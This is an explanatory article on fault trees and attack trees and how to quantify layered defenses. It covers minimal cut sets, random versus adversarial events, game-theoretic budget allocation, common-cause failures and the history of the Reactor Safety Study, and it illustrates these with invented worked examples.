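# Attack trees and fault trees for quantifying layered defenses

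## What fault trees and attack trees represent

Fault trees and attack trees are diagrams that break one unwanted event down into the smaller events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study how a system fails when its parts fail, and security analysts use attack trees to study how an opponent could make it fail. Both are common tools for examining layered defenses, in which harm requires getting past more than one protective measure, such as a safe inside a locked and guarded room or an online account behind a password and a one-time code.

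Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) insist in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, that a fault tree is a qualitative model that happens to be convenient to quantify. The same is true of an attack tree. People usually want a number from such a tree, most often the probability that every layer fails, but the analyst draws the tree first, and it does not depend on the number. If the tree is wrong, the number will be wrong too, even if the arithmetic is correct.

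### Top event, gates and leaves

The top event, at the head of the tree, is the single outcome whose causes the analyst wants to find. In an attack tree, it is the attacker's goal. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. Their examples include the loss of a submerged submarine and a car that does not start when the driver turns the key.

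Gates are nodes that combine events, and they connect the top event to everything below it. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. At the bottom are the leaves, events that the analyst does not break down further. The analyst may stop at an event because it is a basic fault, because it matters too little, or because nobody has the information to go deeper. For calculating a probability, Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at the level of component failures for which data exist. Whether an event is a leaf therefore depends on the analyst's choices, and the same pump failure could be a leaf in one tree and the top event of another.

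The engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories who devised the fault tree explained it with a domestic hot-water tank, in a 1962 study that Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints. The top event is that the tank bursts. Two things must be true together for that to happen: the relief valve has failed, and the gas burner keeps heating the water. The burner keeps heating if the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller, or the controller fails to act on the gas valve, or the gas valve fails to close. With a plus sign for OR and a multiplication dot for AND, the whole tree fits on one line:

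burst = relief valve fails · (sensor fails + controller fails + gas valve fails)

The inputs of an AND gate together cause its output. Vesely and colleagues explain that each input of an OR gate is instead a more specific description of the output event, not a cause of it. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is one way for "the valve is closed" to be true. They use this distinction to check finished trees. If a cause seems to pass upward through an OR gate, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate.

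No fault tree or attack tree is complete. Vesely and colleagues describe a fault tree as covering only the faults that the analyst finds credible and that contribute to its top event. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) recommends giving a draft attack tree to someone else to add what the first person missed, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He concedes that the analyst may still have forgotten an attack.

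### Minimal cut sets

The most useful thing to extract from a tree, before calculating any numbers, is its list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of leaves that together cause the top event, but no longer suffice if any one of them is removed. The hot-water tank has three, each consisting of the relief valve failure and one of the three failures in the heating control.

For a large tree the list is not obvious, and Boolean algebra supplies it. Vesely and colleagues work through a small case in which two pumps feed a reactor through a single valve. The top event is that no water reaches the reactor. Write V for "the valve fails closed" and P1 and P2 for the failures of the two pumps. Their calculation starts from a tree in which the same leaves appear in several places, so that the top event comes out as

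(P1 + P2 + V) · (V + P1·P2)

Multiplying out gives six terms:

P1·V + P1·P1·P2 + P2·V + P2·P1·P2 + V·V + V·P1·P2

Two rules shorten this. An event combined with itself is just that event, so V·V becomes V and P1·P1·P2 becomes P1·P2. Any longer term that contains V can also be dropped, because V alone causes the top event. This leaves V + P1·P2, so the minimal cut sets are the valve by itself and the two pumps together.

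That result shows where the system has layers and where it has none. The second pump protects against the loss of the first, but not against a valve failure, which can cut off the water by itself. In general, a minimal cut set with only one leaf means that a single event defeats the whole defense.

The list of minimal cut sets is also safer to reason from than the tree diagram, because logically equivalent trees have the same minimal cut sets even if two analysts draw them quite differently. In an attack tree, each minimal cut set is one complete way to reach the attacker's goal.

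### Where the two trees came from

According to Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000), H. Watson of Bell Labs developed the fault tree with A. Mearns around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile for the US Air Force. A Boeing guide to the method for aircraft designers dates it to 1962, the year of the Bell study. The study sought to find the elements of the system whose failure would significantly raise the probability of an inadvertent launch. Dave Haasl of Boeing took up the method in 1963, and Boeing later applied it to the entire Minuteman system. Haasl later co-authored the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the leading technical source on how to do the analysis.

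Security researchers borrowed the idea thirty years after Bell Labs. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2014) credits Weiss with the first graphical technique for modeling attacks, the "threat logic tree" of 1991. The goal in Weiss's example was to obtain administrator privileges on a UNIX computer, and the leaves included looking over the administrator's shoulder and corrupting an operator. Kordy and colleagues trace the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and others, although later writers often credit Schneier alone. Schneier's claim is fairly strong, since he filed a patent on the technique in December 1996, three years before his article appeared in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*.

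The article's main example is a physical safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or arranging for a faulty installation that makes it easy to open later. An OR gate joins these four alternatives. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which requires both eavesdropping on a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it, so an AND gate joins those two steps. Schneier then marks every leaf "possible" or "impossible" and works upward. An OR gate is possible if any input is possible, and an AND gate is possible only if all its inputs are. With his illustrative markings, the possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

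### One mathematical object

Schneier's rule for carrying "possible" up an attack tree is also the rule for carrying failures up a fault tree to the top event. In *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021) prove that attack trees and fault trees are mathematically the same object in their basic forms, called static trees.

Budde and colleagues argue in three steps. They first define a single structure for writing down both fault trees and attack trees. It consists of a finite set of nodes, a label on each node (AND, OR or leaf), and a list of each node's children. The structure must be connected, contain no loops, and have exactly one node at the top. The leaves are exactly the nodes without children. A node may have more than one parent, so some of these "trees" are not trees in the strict sense.

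Any fault tree or attack tree defines a Boolean function, called the structure function. Its input is the set of leaves that have occurred, and it returns true if the top event follows and false otherwise. The function is defined the same way whether the leaves are broken parts or an intruder's actions.

Neither tree contains a "not", so if a set of leaves is enough for the top event, adding another leaf can never undo it. A set of leaves therefore brings about the top event exactly when it contains at least one minimal cut set, which means the minimal cut sets determine the whole function. Budde and colleagues take the collection of minimal cut sets as the tree's formal meaning, and this collection is the same whether the tree is called a fault tree or an attack tree.

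A fault tree and an attack tree for the same wooden fence gate can have the same structure. In the fault tree, the gate breaks if the planks rot or if the hinges rust, which requires iron hinges, humid air and enough time. In the attack tree, an intruder gets through by cracking the planks or by dislodging the hinges, which requires a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form "a, or else b and c and d", so any procedure that finds the minimal cut sets of a fault tree will also find the routes in an attack tree. In both cases, the number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, and analysts of large fault trees sometimes search only for the small cut sets.

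The equivalence covers only static trees. Researchers have since extended both fault trees and attack trees with gates for the order of events, with repairs and with defensive measures, and the extensions have diverged. A static tree cannot represent the order of events, which can matter even for the hot-water tank. The Bell engineers observed that a burst is more likely if the relief valve fails before the heating control does. If the control fails while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement, and somebody presumably shuts the system down and repairs it.

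In their basic form, fault trees and attack trees differ in what their leaves represent. A leaf in a fault tree is something that happens to a part of the system. In its plan for the Minuteman analysis, Boeing told its contractors to assume that failures occur at random, and it excluded human intervention from its definition of a fault. Vesely and colleagues include human error, but an operator's mistake is still unintended. A leaf in an attack tree is a deliberate step by an attacker, so the same tree can look very different depending on who the attacker is. Schneier notes that organized criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, whereas bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

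The two trees therefore also differ in their attributes, the quantities that analysts attach to the leaves and carry up the tree. For a fault tree, an attribute is typically a probability or a failure rate. For an attack tree, it may also be the attacker's cost, time or skill, or the need for special equipment. The rules for combining these values can differ even at identical gates. For example, if two machine parts in simultaneous use feed an AND gate, both have failed once the longer-lasting one has, so the gate takes the longer time. If a lone burglar must disable an alarm and quiet a dog, he does them one after the other, so the AND gate adds the times. OR gates also follow different rules in the two trees when the attribute is probability.

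### The records store

A small example makes these definitions concrete. The system and all its numbers are inventions, with values that keep the arithmetic easy.

An organization keeps confidential records in a database. To read them there, a user must pass a login check, which confirms who the user is, and then an authorization check, which determines whether that user may see the records. An export filter inspects whatever leaves the organization's network. The organization also keeps backup copies. An attacker who obtains a backup avoids both checks but still has to get the data out through the same export filter.

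The top event is that records leave without authorization. In outline the tree looks like this:

- Records leave without authorization (OR gate)
  - Route A (AND gate)
    - The attempt passes the login check
    - The attempt passes the authorization check
    - The attempt passes the export filter
  - Route B (AND gate)
    - The attempt obtains a backup copy
    - The attempt passes the export filter

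The export filter appears twice in the outline, but it is a single filter and so a single leaf with two parents. Each of the tree's four leaves has a pass probability and a cost. The pass probability is the probability that the layer fails to stop one attempt. For the backup leaf, the layer is whatever protects the backup copies. The cost is what the attacker has to spend on that step.

| Leaf | Pass probability | Attacker's cost (thousands of dollars) |
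|---|---|---|
| Login check | 0.1 | 10 |
| Authorization check | 0.1 | 15 |
| Backup copy | 0.04 | 40 |
| Export filter | 0.05 | 10 |

There are two minimal cut sets:

- Route A: login check, authorization check, export filter
- Route B: backup copy, export filter

If L, Z, B and E stand for the login, authorization, backup and export leaves, the top event is L·Z·E + B·E, which equals E·(L·Z + B). An analyst could therefore have drawn the tree with an AND gate at the top, joining the export filter to everything else, and the tree would still represent the same two routes.

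Neither route consists of a single leaf, so within this tree the store has a layered defense. The export filter lies on both routes. Vesely and colleagues also describe the counterpart of a cut set, the minimal path set, which is a smallest set of leaves whose non-occurrence prevents the top event. For the records store, the filter is enough on its own if it holds. If it fails, the backup protection must hold, along with either the login check or the authorization check.

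All of that follows from the structure of the tree, without any numbers from the table, so it is only as accurate as the tree. For example, the tree has no leaf for an employee who bypasses the export filter by photographing a screen. The tree also doesn't record why a layer fails. An attempt may pass the login check because a software fault has left the check switched off, or because somebody has stolen a password.

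## Sorting events into random failures and attacker choices

The first step in quantifying a tree is to classify each leaf as a random failure or an attacker's choice. A software fault that switches off the records store's login check will probably occur about as often next year as it did last year, but a thief with a stolen password may come back more often once he learns that it works. Estimating both probabilities from past records assumes that the thief, like the fault, will keep to about the same rate.

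### The sorting test

For each leaf, the analyst asks whether its probability would change if someone who wanted the top event knew the design. If it would not, the leaf is a random event. If it would, because the event happens only when an attacker decides to cause it, the leaf is a chosen event. Some leaves are mixed, meaning that they can happen by chance but an attacker can also cause them or wait for them. Outages are the usual example, since a storm can cut the power to an alarm, but a burglar can also cut the cable or wait for a storm.

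The question mentions the design because attackers can often find out about it. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) make a similar distinction in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, crediting probabilistic risk analysis with success on natural and engineering hazards but pointing out that terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities. Being the last protection against a burst does not make a hot-water tank's relief valve corrode faster, but it would lead a saboteur who knew about it to target the valve.

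A human action can be a random event or an attacker's choice. If a tired operator opens the wrong valve at the end of a shift, the event is random, but if he opens it because a caller has impersonated his supervisor, it is the attacker's choice.

Analysts sort events before calculating probabilities because the calculation depends on the type of event. Budde and colleagues explain that, at an OR gate, analysts of failures calculate the probability that at least one input occurs. Analysts of attacks typically take only the highest probability among the inputs, since an attacker may choose only the most promising option.

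### The records store, leaf by leaf

None of the four leaves in the records store is purely random. The login leaf is chosen, because an attacker who knows that one old account lacks a one-time code will try to steal that account's password. The authorization leaf is also chosen, because the attacker can look for an account whose permissions already cover the records, or persuade an administrator to widen them. The backup leaf is chosen too, because anyone who knows where the copies are and who handles them knows whom to bribe.

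The export filter is easy to misclassify. Suppose its maintenance log lists a few hours of outage each month, all from crashes and software updates. An analyst might treat the filter like a pump with a failure history and enter the fraction of time it is down as the probability of a random event. That is reasonable for an employee who accidentally attaches the wrong file to an email, provided such accidents are no more likely during an outage than at any other time. But an attacker who has already copied the records can wait for the next update, or flood the filter with traffic until it stops inspecting anything. Even if the total hours of outage are the same, an attacker's attempt is much more likely to fall within them. The leaf is therefore mixed, and calculating it properly takes a tree that holds both random failures and attacker choices.

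A leaf that represents an attacker's choice can still have a probability. The login check's 0.1 applies to the current defenses and attackers, and the analyst cannot assume it will stay at 0.1 if either changes.

### Reliability theory or game theory

Fault trees belong to reliability theory, the study of how systems of fallible parts keep working or fail. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In 2004 Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, considered which of the two should be the model for security. She argues in CREATE's *Game-Theoretic and Reliability Methods for Counterterrorism and Security*, the abstract of a webinar for a terrorism research center at the University of Southern California, that reliability theory is necessary but not sufficient, because an intelligent adversary may switch strategy to get around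 a protective measure or disable it.

The opening chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* (Bier, Cox and Azaiez, 2009) gives the fullest version of the argument. To evaluate a new protective measure, reliability analysts generally add it to the model and run the same threat again. Bier and her co-authors argue that this will usually overstate the measure's benefit, often by a lot. Their example is equipment to sterilize anthrax in every US post office. If the public knew about it, the next attacker might send the anthrax by a private courier.

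They make a related objection to a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used for chemical facilities:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here is the probability of an attack in a given period, and vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds. Multiplying their averages can give a badly wrong estimate if attackers prefer vulnerable targets. In a hypothetical example, two equally valuable plants have vulnerabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and an attacker strikes the weaker one once a year. The average threat is 0.5 and the average vulnerability is 0.3, so multiplying them gives 0.15 successful attacks per plant per year. The true average is 0.25, because the stronger plant is never attacked and the weaker one suffers 0.5 successful attacks a year.

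Using separate values for each plant would remove that error, but the threat value might still be unstable. If the owner rates the threat to a plant as high, he may protect it so well that nobody attacks it. If he rates the threat as low and leaves the plant exposed, an attacker who learns of this has a reason to attack it. Bier, Cox and Azaiez call such estimates self-defeating and doubt that a fixed probability of attack exists when the attacker can respond to the defender's estimate.

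However, they do not recommend replacing reliability theory with pure game theory. Game-theoretic models are hard to build and validate, and some assume that both sides can calculate unrealistically well. Many also assume that the players share the same beliefs about the game's structure and payoffs. Such assumptions can matter less when a game is repeated, because people learn by trial and error, but nobody can learn this way from an attack that takes long preparation and can happen only once. In experiments on bargaining and similar games, game theory has had only limited success at predicting what people do.

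In Bier's proposals for combining the two fields, a reliability model gives the probability that an attack succeeds for each combination of attack and defense, and a game-theoretic model uses those probabilities to predict which combination the two sides will choose. Much of the early work covered only simple systems. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, start from results for series systems, which fail if any component fails (a single OR gate in a fault tree), and parallel systems, which fail only if all components do (a single AND gate). They argue for extending the theory to more complicated structures, which any realistic layered defense will need, since even the records store has both kinds of gate.

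The 2009 chapter favors a further simplification: the defender acts first, and the attacker makes the best response to the defenses he finds. The defender works out that response for each possible defense and picks the defense that leaves the least damage. This avoids endless reasoning about what each side believes the other believes, but still accounts for an attacker who looks for the weakest point. The result can go back into an ordinary risk model. This seems a sensible compromise, since reliability analysis leaves out the attacker's response, and a defender can often estimate it without solving a full game.

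### Protecting two buildings

Whether an event is random or chosen also affects where a defender should spend money. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, work out how to divide a limited budget among several sites. They find that the defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect if the threat strikes by chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Both answers differ from the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

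*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives formulas for both cases. The damage left at site i is bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ, or zero if the site has more protection than it needs. Here bᵢ is the expected damage if the threat strikes the site when it is unprotected, aᵢ is the reduction in damage per unit of spending, and xᵢ is the amount spent there.

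For a random threat that strikes site i with a fixed probability πᵢ, the defender minimizes the average damage:

Σ πᵢ · max(bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ, 0)

Each unit of spending at site i saves πᵢaᵢ. The defender therefore fully protects the site where πᵢaᵢ is largest, then the site where it is next largest, and so on until the money runs out. At most one site needs to end up with partial protection.

Against an adversary, the defender minimizes the largest damage left at any site. The solution is

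xᵢ = max((bᵢ − θ)/aᵢ, 0)

where θ is the damage level at which this spending exactly uses up the budget. (If the budget covers full protection everywhere, θ is zero.) Every site that receives money ends up at the same level θ, and a site that was already below θ receives nothing.

An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. A company has a warehouse and an office. Without protection, the loss would be $10 million at the warehouse or $6 million at the office. Each $1 million spent on protecting a building reduces the loss there by $2 million, and the budget is $4 million. The random threat is a flood, which hits the office three times out of four. The adversary is an arsonist who picks the building where he can do more damage. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

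| Plan | Spent on warehouse | Spent on office | Damage left at warehouse | Damage left at office | Average damage per flood | Damage per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against floods | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Best against the arsonist | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional to possible loss | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

Against floods, $1 million of protection saves an average of $1.5 million at the office but only $0.5 million at the warehouse, so the company protects the office completely and spends what is left on the warehouse. The arsonist would respond by burning down the warehouse. Against him, the company has to divide the money so that he would do equal damage at either building. The proportional plan is second best in both cases.

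In the game that Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum analyze, both sides choose at the same time, so the attacker does not see the defender's allocation. The defender's best plan is still the one that equalizes the two buildings. The arsonist's best strategy is to attack each building with probability one half, which looks like a random event. If the company treated that probability as fixed and used it in the formula for random threats, the flood plan would appear as good as the equalizing plan, since both leave an average damage of $4 million. But if the company switched to the flood plan and the arsonist found out, he would attack the warehouse every time, and the damage would be $8 million.

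The company needs to know how often each building floods to plan for floods, but it can plan for the arsonist without attack frequencies if it knows the possible damage and the effect of spending.

Both results depend on the strong assumptions that damage falls linearly as spending rises and that the attacker values each site exactly as the defender does. An arsonist who cared more about publicity than about the cost of the damage might prefer the office, which would make the equal split wrong. The general advice to concentrate spending against random failures and spread it against an attacker is more likely to apply to a real system than any exact division of the money.

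### Opportunistic attackers

Many real attackers are less well informed than this arsonist. A car thief may try every door handle along a street, and a fraudster may send the same email to a million addresses knowing nothing about the recipients. Planning for a well-informed adversary when there is none can waste money. In the example, it raises the average damage from floods from $2 million to $4 million. Seth Guikema, who reviews the field in the second chapter of the 2009 volume, also acknowledges that researchers have not fully explored how well the assumptions of game-theoretic models match reality.

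According to Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, a random model applies when the attacker chooses targets independently of what the defender does. Even an attacker who acts deliberately can meet this condition. The email fraudster plans his crime, but he does not choose addresses according to the spam filters behind them. For each recipient, his emails therefore arrive almost at random, and past frequency is a fair guide to future frequency. Whether an email gets through is a separate matter, since he may well reword his messages to get past common filters.

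Whether an attack counts as random can also depend on how much the defender is responsible for. A thief who tries every handle is a random threat to the owner of one parked car, but not to a company that owns every car on the street, because if it locks half of them, he will take one of the others. The same applies to the records store. A random model fits reasonably well if an intruder tries one stolen password and gives up, but not if he fails at the login check and then looks for a backup copy, even if he knew nothing about the store when he started.

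There is some evidence that determined attackers adapt. Guikema cites work by the economist Todd Sandler and others suggesting that terrorists switch from one form of attack to another, such as from hijackings to assassinations, when governments deter the first. That is a good reason not to use a random model for organized groups with time to plan, but it is little evidence of how people who send bulk email behave.

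A defender will often face both kinds of attacker at once. Suppose burglars replace the floods in the two-building example. A fraction p of the burglaries are by someone who knows the defenses and goes wherever the most damage is possible. The rest are by opportunists, who hit the office three times out of four because it is closer to the station. Average damage is 2(1 − p) + 8p under the flood plan and always 4 under the equalizing plan. These are equal when p is one third. Below that, the company does better to treat all burglars as random, and above it, to treat them all as strategic. Because damage falls linearly with spending, no plan between these two beats the better of them. The one-third threshold is specific to these numbers, but the example shows that a random model of attackers can be the right choice even when a few of them are well informed.

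## Calculating a fault tree for layers that fail at random

If every leaf in a tree is a random event, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event in three steps: find a probability for each leaf, find the minimal cut sets, and combine the two. The second step uses Boolean algebra, as in the example of the two pumps and the valve. The other two require some probability theory, and the result can be badly wrong if the analyst treats related failures as independent.

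### Leaf probabilities from failure rates

Data on components usually come as failure rates. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails at least once in t hours is

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

Vesely and colleagues list a representative rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for a running electric motor. Over a year of continuous use (8,760 hours), λt is 0.0876 and p is 0.084. For probabilities below 0.1, analysts often skip the exponential and use λt as p, which overestimates p by at most about 5 percent.

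A constant rate means that an old motor is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real components often fail more when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, and when they wear out. Vesely and colleagues recommend the constant-rate model for order-of-magnitude results and more elaborate distributions for finer ones, but the data are seldom good enough for finer results. Their table gives a range of 3×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁵ per hour for the same motor, so its probability of failing within a year could be from 0.026 to 0.23. In an extreme environment, the listed rate is a hundred times higher.

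The right value for t is less obvious for a protective layer that spends most of its time on standby, as many do. The relevant probability is that the layer is down when it is needed. If an alarm reports every failure immediately, this probability is roughly λ times the average repair time. If failures go unnoticed until the next test, a failed layer stays down for half the test interval T on average, so the probability is roughly λT/2.

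How quickly failures are found and repaired can greatly affect the probability that a layer is down. For a layer that fails once in 100,000 hours on average, this probability is about 0.00024 with an alarm and repairs within a day, 0.0037 with monthly tests and no alarm, and 0.044 with yearly tests and no alarm. The last figure is nearly 200 times the first, so an analyst needs the maintenance schedule as well as the failure rate.

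For some components, time hardly matters, and the data give a probability of failure per demand instead. An emergency diesel plant, for example, fails to start about 3 times in 100 attempts.

### Combining the leaves

Suppose all four leaves of the records store were random and independent, although none is. The export filter's 0.05, for instance, could describe a filter that fails silently about once every ten months and is tested monthly.

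A minimal cut set needs all its leaves, so its probability is their product:

- Route A: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005
- Route B: 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002

Adding these gives 0.0025. This sum, called the rare-event approximation, is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which both routes are open. At least one of the login and authorization checks holds with probability 0.99, and the backup protection holds with probability 0.96, so an attempt reaches the export filter with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.0496. Multiplying by the filter's 0.05 gives the exact answer, 0.00248. The difference of 0.00002 is the probability that all four layers fail together.

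According to Vesely and colleagues, the approximation is generally within 10 percent of the true value when the result is below 0.1, and any error is an overestimate. It is useful for large trees because analysts can add up the most probable cut sets and ignore the rest. It is inaccurate when layers are likely to fail. For example, ten single-leaf cut sets with a probability of 0.2 each add up to 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the true value is 0.89.

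The sum also shows which leaf to improve. Route B contributes 80 percent of the total and route A 20 percent. Halving the backup leaf's probability would lower the total by 40 percent, and halving the login leaf's would lower it by 10 percent. Halving the export filter's probability would lower the total by 50 percent, because the filter is in both cut sets.

### Leaves that appear more than once

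An analyst can skip the cut sets and work up the tree gate by gate if every leaf is independent and appears only once. He multiplies the inputs at an AND gate, and at an OR gate with inputs p and q he calculates p + q − pq. In the outline of the records store, the export filter appears twice, so this method gives 0.002499 instead of 0.00248. That small overestimate is harmless, but a repeated leaf below an AND gate can make the calculated probability of failure far too low.

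A tree from Budde and colleagues is enough to show this:

AND(OR(x, y), OR(y, z))

Suppose two burglar alarms share a power supply. The first fails if its sensor fails (x) or the power supply fails (y), and the second fails if its own sensor fails (z) or the power supply fails (y). If each leaf has a probability of 0.1, each OR gate gives 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, and multiplying at the AND gate gives 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361.

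But a power failure alone disables both alarms. The minimal cut sets are y by itself and x with z, so the true probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109, three times the gate-by-gate answer. That answer should look suspicious because it is lower than the probability of a power failure. It is too low because the calculation treats the power supply as two independent supplies.

Software can avoid the mistake with a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about the leaves. For the two alarms, the questions could run as follows:

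1. Has the power supply failed? If so, both alarms are down. If not, go on.
2. Has the first sensor failed? If not, the first alarm works, and the top event does not occur. If so, go on.
3. Has the second sensor failed? If so, both alarms are down. If not, the second one works.

The program calculates from the last question back to the first. At each question, with p as the probability of a "yes", it applies the rule

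P = p × (P after "yes") + (1 − p) × (P after "no")

The probability is 0.1 at the third question, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at the second, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 at the first. The power supply appears at most once on any path through the diagram, so the program can't count it as two separate events.

Different paths often lead to the same remaining questions, and the program stores and calculates these only once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, use the same diagrams for attack trees whose branches share leaves. Their algorithm visits each node once, so the work grows in proportion to the diagram's size. In the worst case, the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, but they note that it is usually compact in practice. They also save time by calculating self-contained parts of the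 tree separately.

### Common causes

A binary decision diagram can't account for a common cause that, unlike the shared power supply, the analyst has left out of the tree. Such causes are easy to miss. To find them, Vesely and colleagues suggest labeling every component with its manufacturer, its location, who maintains it, and its sensitivity to things like heat, floods and dirt. The analyst then searches for minimal cut sets whose components all share a label, since a single cause can bring about the top event by itself only if it triggers every leaf in some cut set. They warn that deciding which of these cut sets need attention is the hardest and slowest part.

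If the records store ran its login and authorization checks on the same server, a single fault there could defeat both, which would raise the probability of route A above 0.0005. That fault alone could complete the route only if the export filter ran on the same server too.

The simplest way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar layers at once, and that the rest are independent. For two layers that each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

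βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two layers fails with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures have a common cause that disables both. The probability that both layers fail is then 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108. If the layers were fully independent, it would be 0.01² = 0.0001, so the common cause makes the pair about eleven times more likely to fail.

The model uses the two-alarm tree, with the common cause in place of the power supply. Adding a third layer exposed to the same common cause would help little, because the probability that all three fail would be 0.001 + 0.009³, or just over 0.001. Halving β for the original two layers, perhaps by buying them from different manufacturers, would reduce the probability that both fail to about 0.0006.

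Analysts estimate β mainly from records of past failures, by finding what fraction of one component type's failures also involved its partner for the same reason. If 20 of 200 hypothetical pump failures also involved the partner pump for the same reason, β would be 0.1. A single site seldom has many shared failures to count, so analysts pool records from many sites, borrow values from similar equipment, or use judgment to adjust a general value for how well the layers are separated. The choice of β matters because the result is nearly proportional to β once β is large. In the example, a β of 0.01 would give 0.0002 and a β of 0.2 would give 0.0021.

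### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale use of these methods was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400). An agency history describes it as a three-year, $3 million project under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. They wanted to know how likely serious reactor accidents were, including the melting of a reactor core, which had never happened in a commercial plant. Some people at the Atomic Energy Commission were unsure that this could be done. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, as wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

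The team combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial event, such as a broken pipe, and trace what could follow. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible sequences of events, and the team narrowed them down to the relatively few that contributed most to the risk of a core melt. Failure data came from both reactors and similar equipment in other industries, and the team used expert judgment to fill the gaps. The team analyzed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred.

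In 1977 the Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and thought the Commission should use it more. The study had identified a check-valve problem as the largest contributor to core melts in one of its two reactors, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The study had also found that small leaks and human errors were important contributors to the overall risk, but the Commission's research priorities did not yet reflect this.

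The reviewers thought much less of the study's absolute probabilities. They considered its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, too small, but they couldn't say what the right factor was or whether the estimates were too high or too low. The study didn't account for operators improvising during an accident, which made its estimates too high, but its treatment of common causes probably made them too low. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study concluded.

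Their harshest criticism was of a calculation about control rods, which shut down a reactor when they are inserted. The study put the probability that a single rod fails to insert at 10⁻⁴, and needed the probability that three particular neighboring rods all fail. It calculated two extremes:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
- If all the rods fail on 1 percent of the occasions when one does, it is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. This is in effect a beta-factor model with β = 0.01.

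The study then took the geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower extreme was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the true value lay midway between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic mean would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues advised giving bounds rather than a single number when the data are this poor.

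They also pointed to an estimate by the Commission's own staff. A test of a reactor in Germany had found its whole emergency shutdown system inoperable. This was the only such failure in 659 reactor-years, a rate of about 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, λT/2 gives a probability of about 6×10⁻⁵ that the system is down when needed, four to five times the study's figure. A rate based on one failure is very uncertain, but the study's method was not obviously better.

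The nuclear industry's reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, draws on earlier reviews for the electric utilities' research institute. It argues that the study's average result was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of 4. But it also estimates that the study's error ranges were 13 times too small. The two sides therefore agreed that the study had claimed too much precision, but disagreed about whether reactors were safer than it had estimated.

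The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figure. According to a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the Commission no longer regarded the figure as reliable. But it kept the method, and according to NASA, the nuclear industry began to use such assessments after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. When the Commission's researchers drafted a new assessment of five plants in 1989, the Commission asked for a peer review before relying on it. Lewis and colleagues had called the original study's peer review inadequate.

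They had also urged wider use of fault trees, and the handbook by Vesely and colleagues was one result. It recommends using Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertainty in the leaves affects the top event's probability. A computer draws a random value for each leaf from its plausible range, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats this many times. The analyst then reports the range containing the middle 90 percent of the results. For example, if each of the three leaves on route A is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent and log-normal, the route's probability is uncertain by a factor of about 7.

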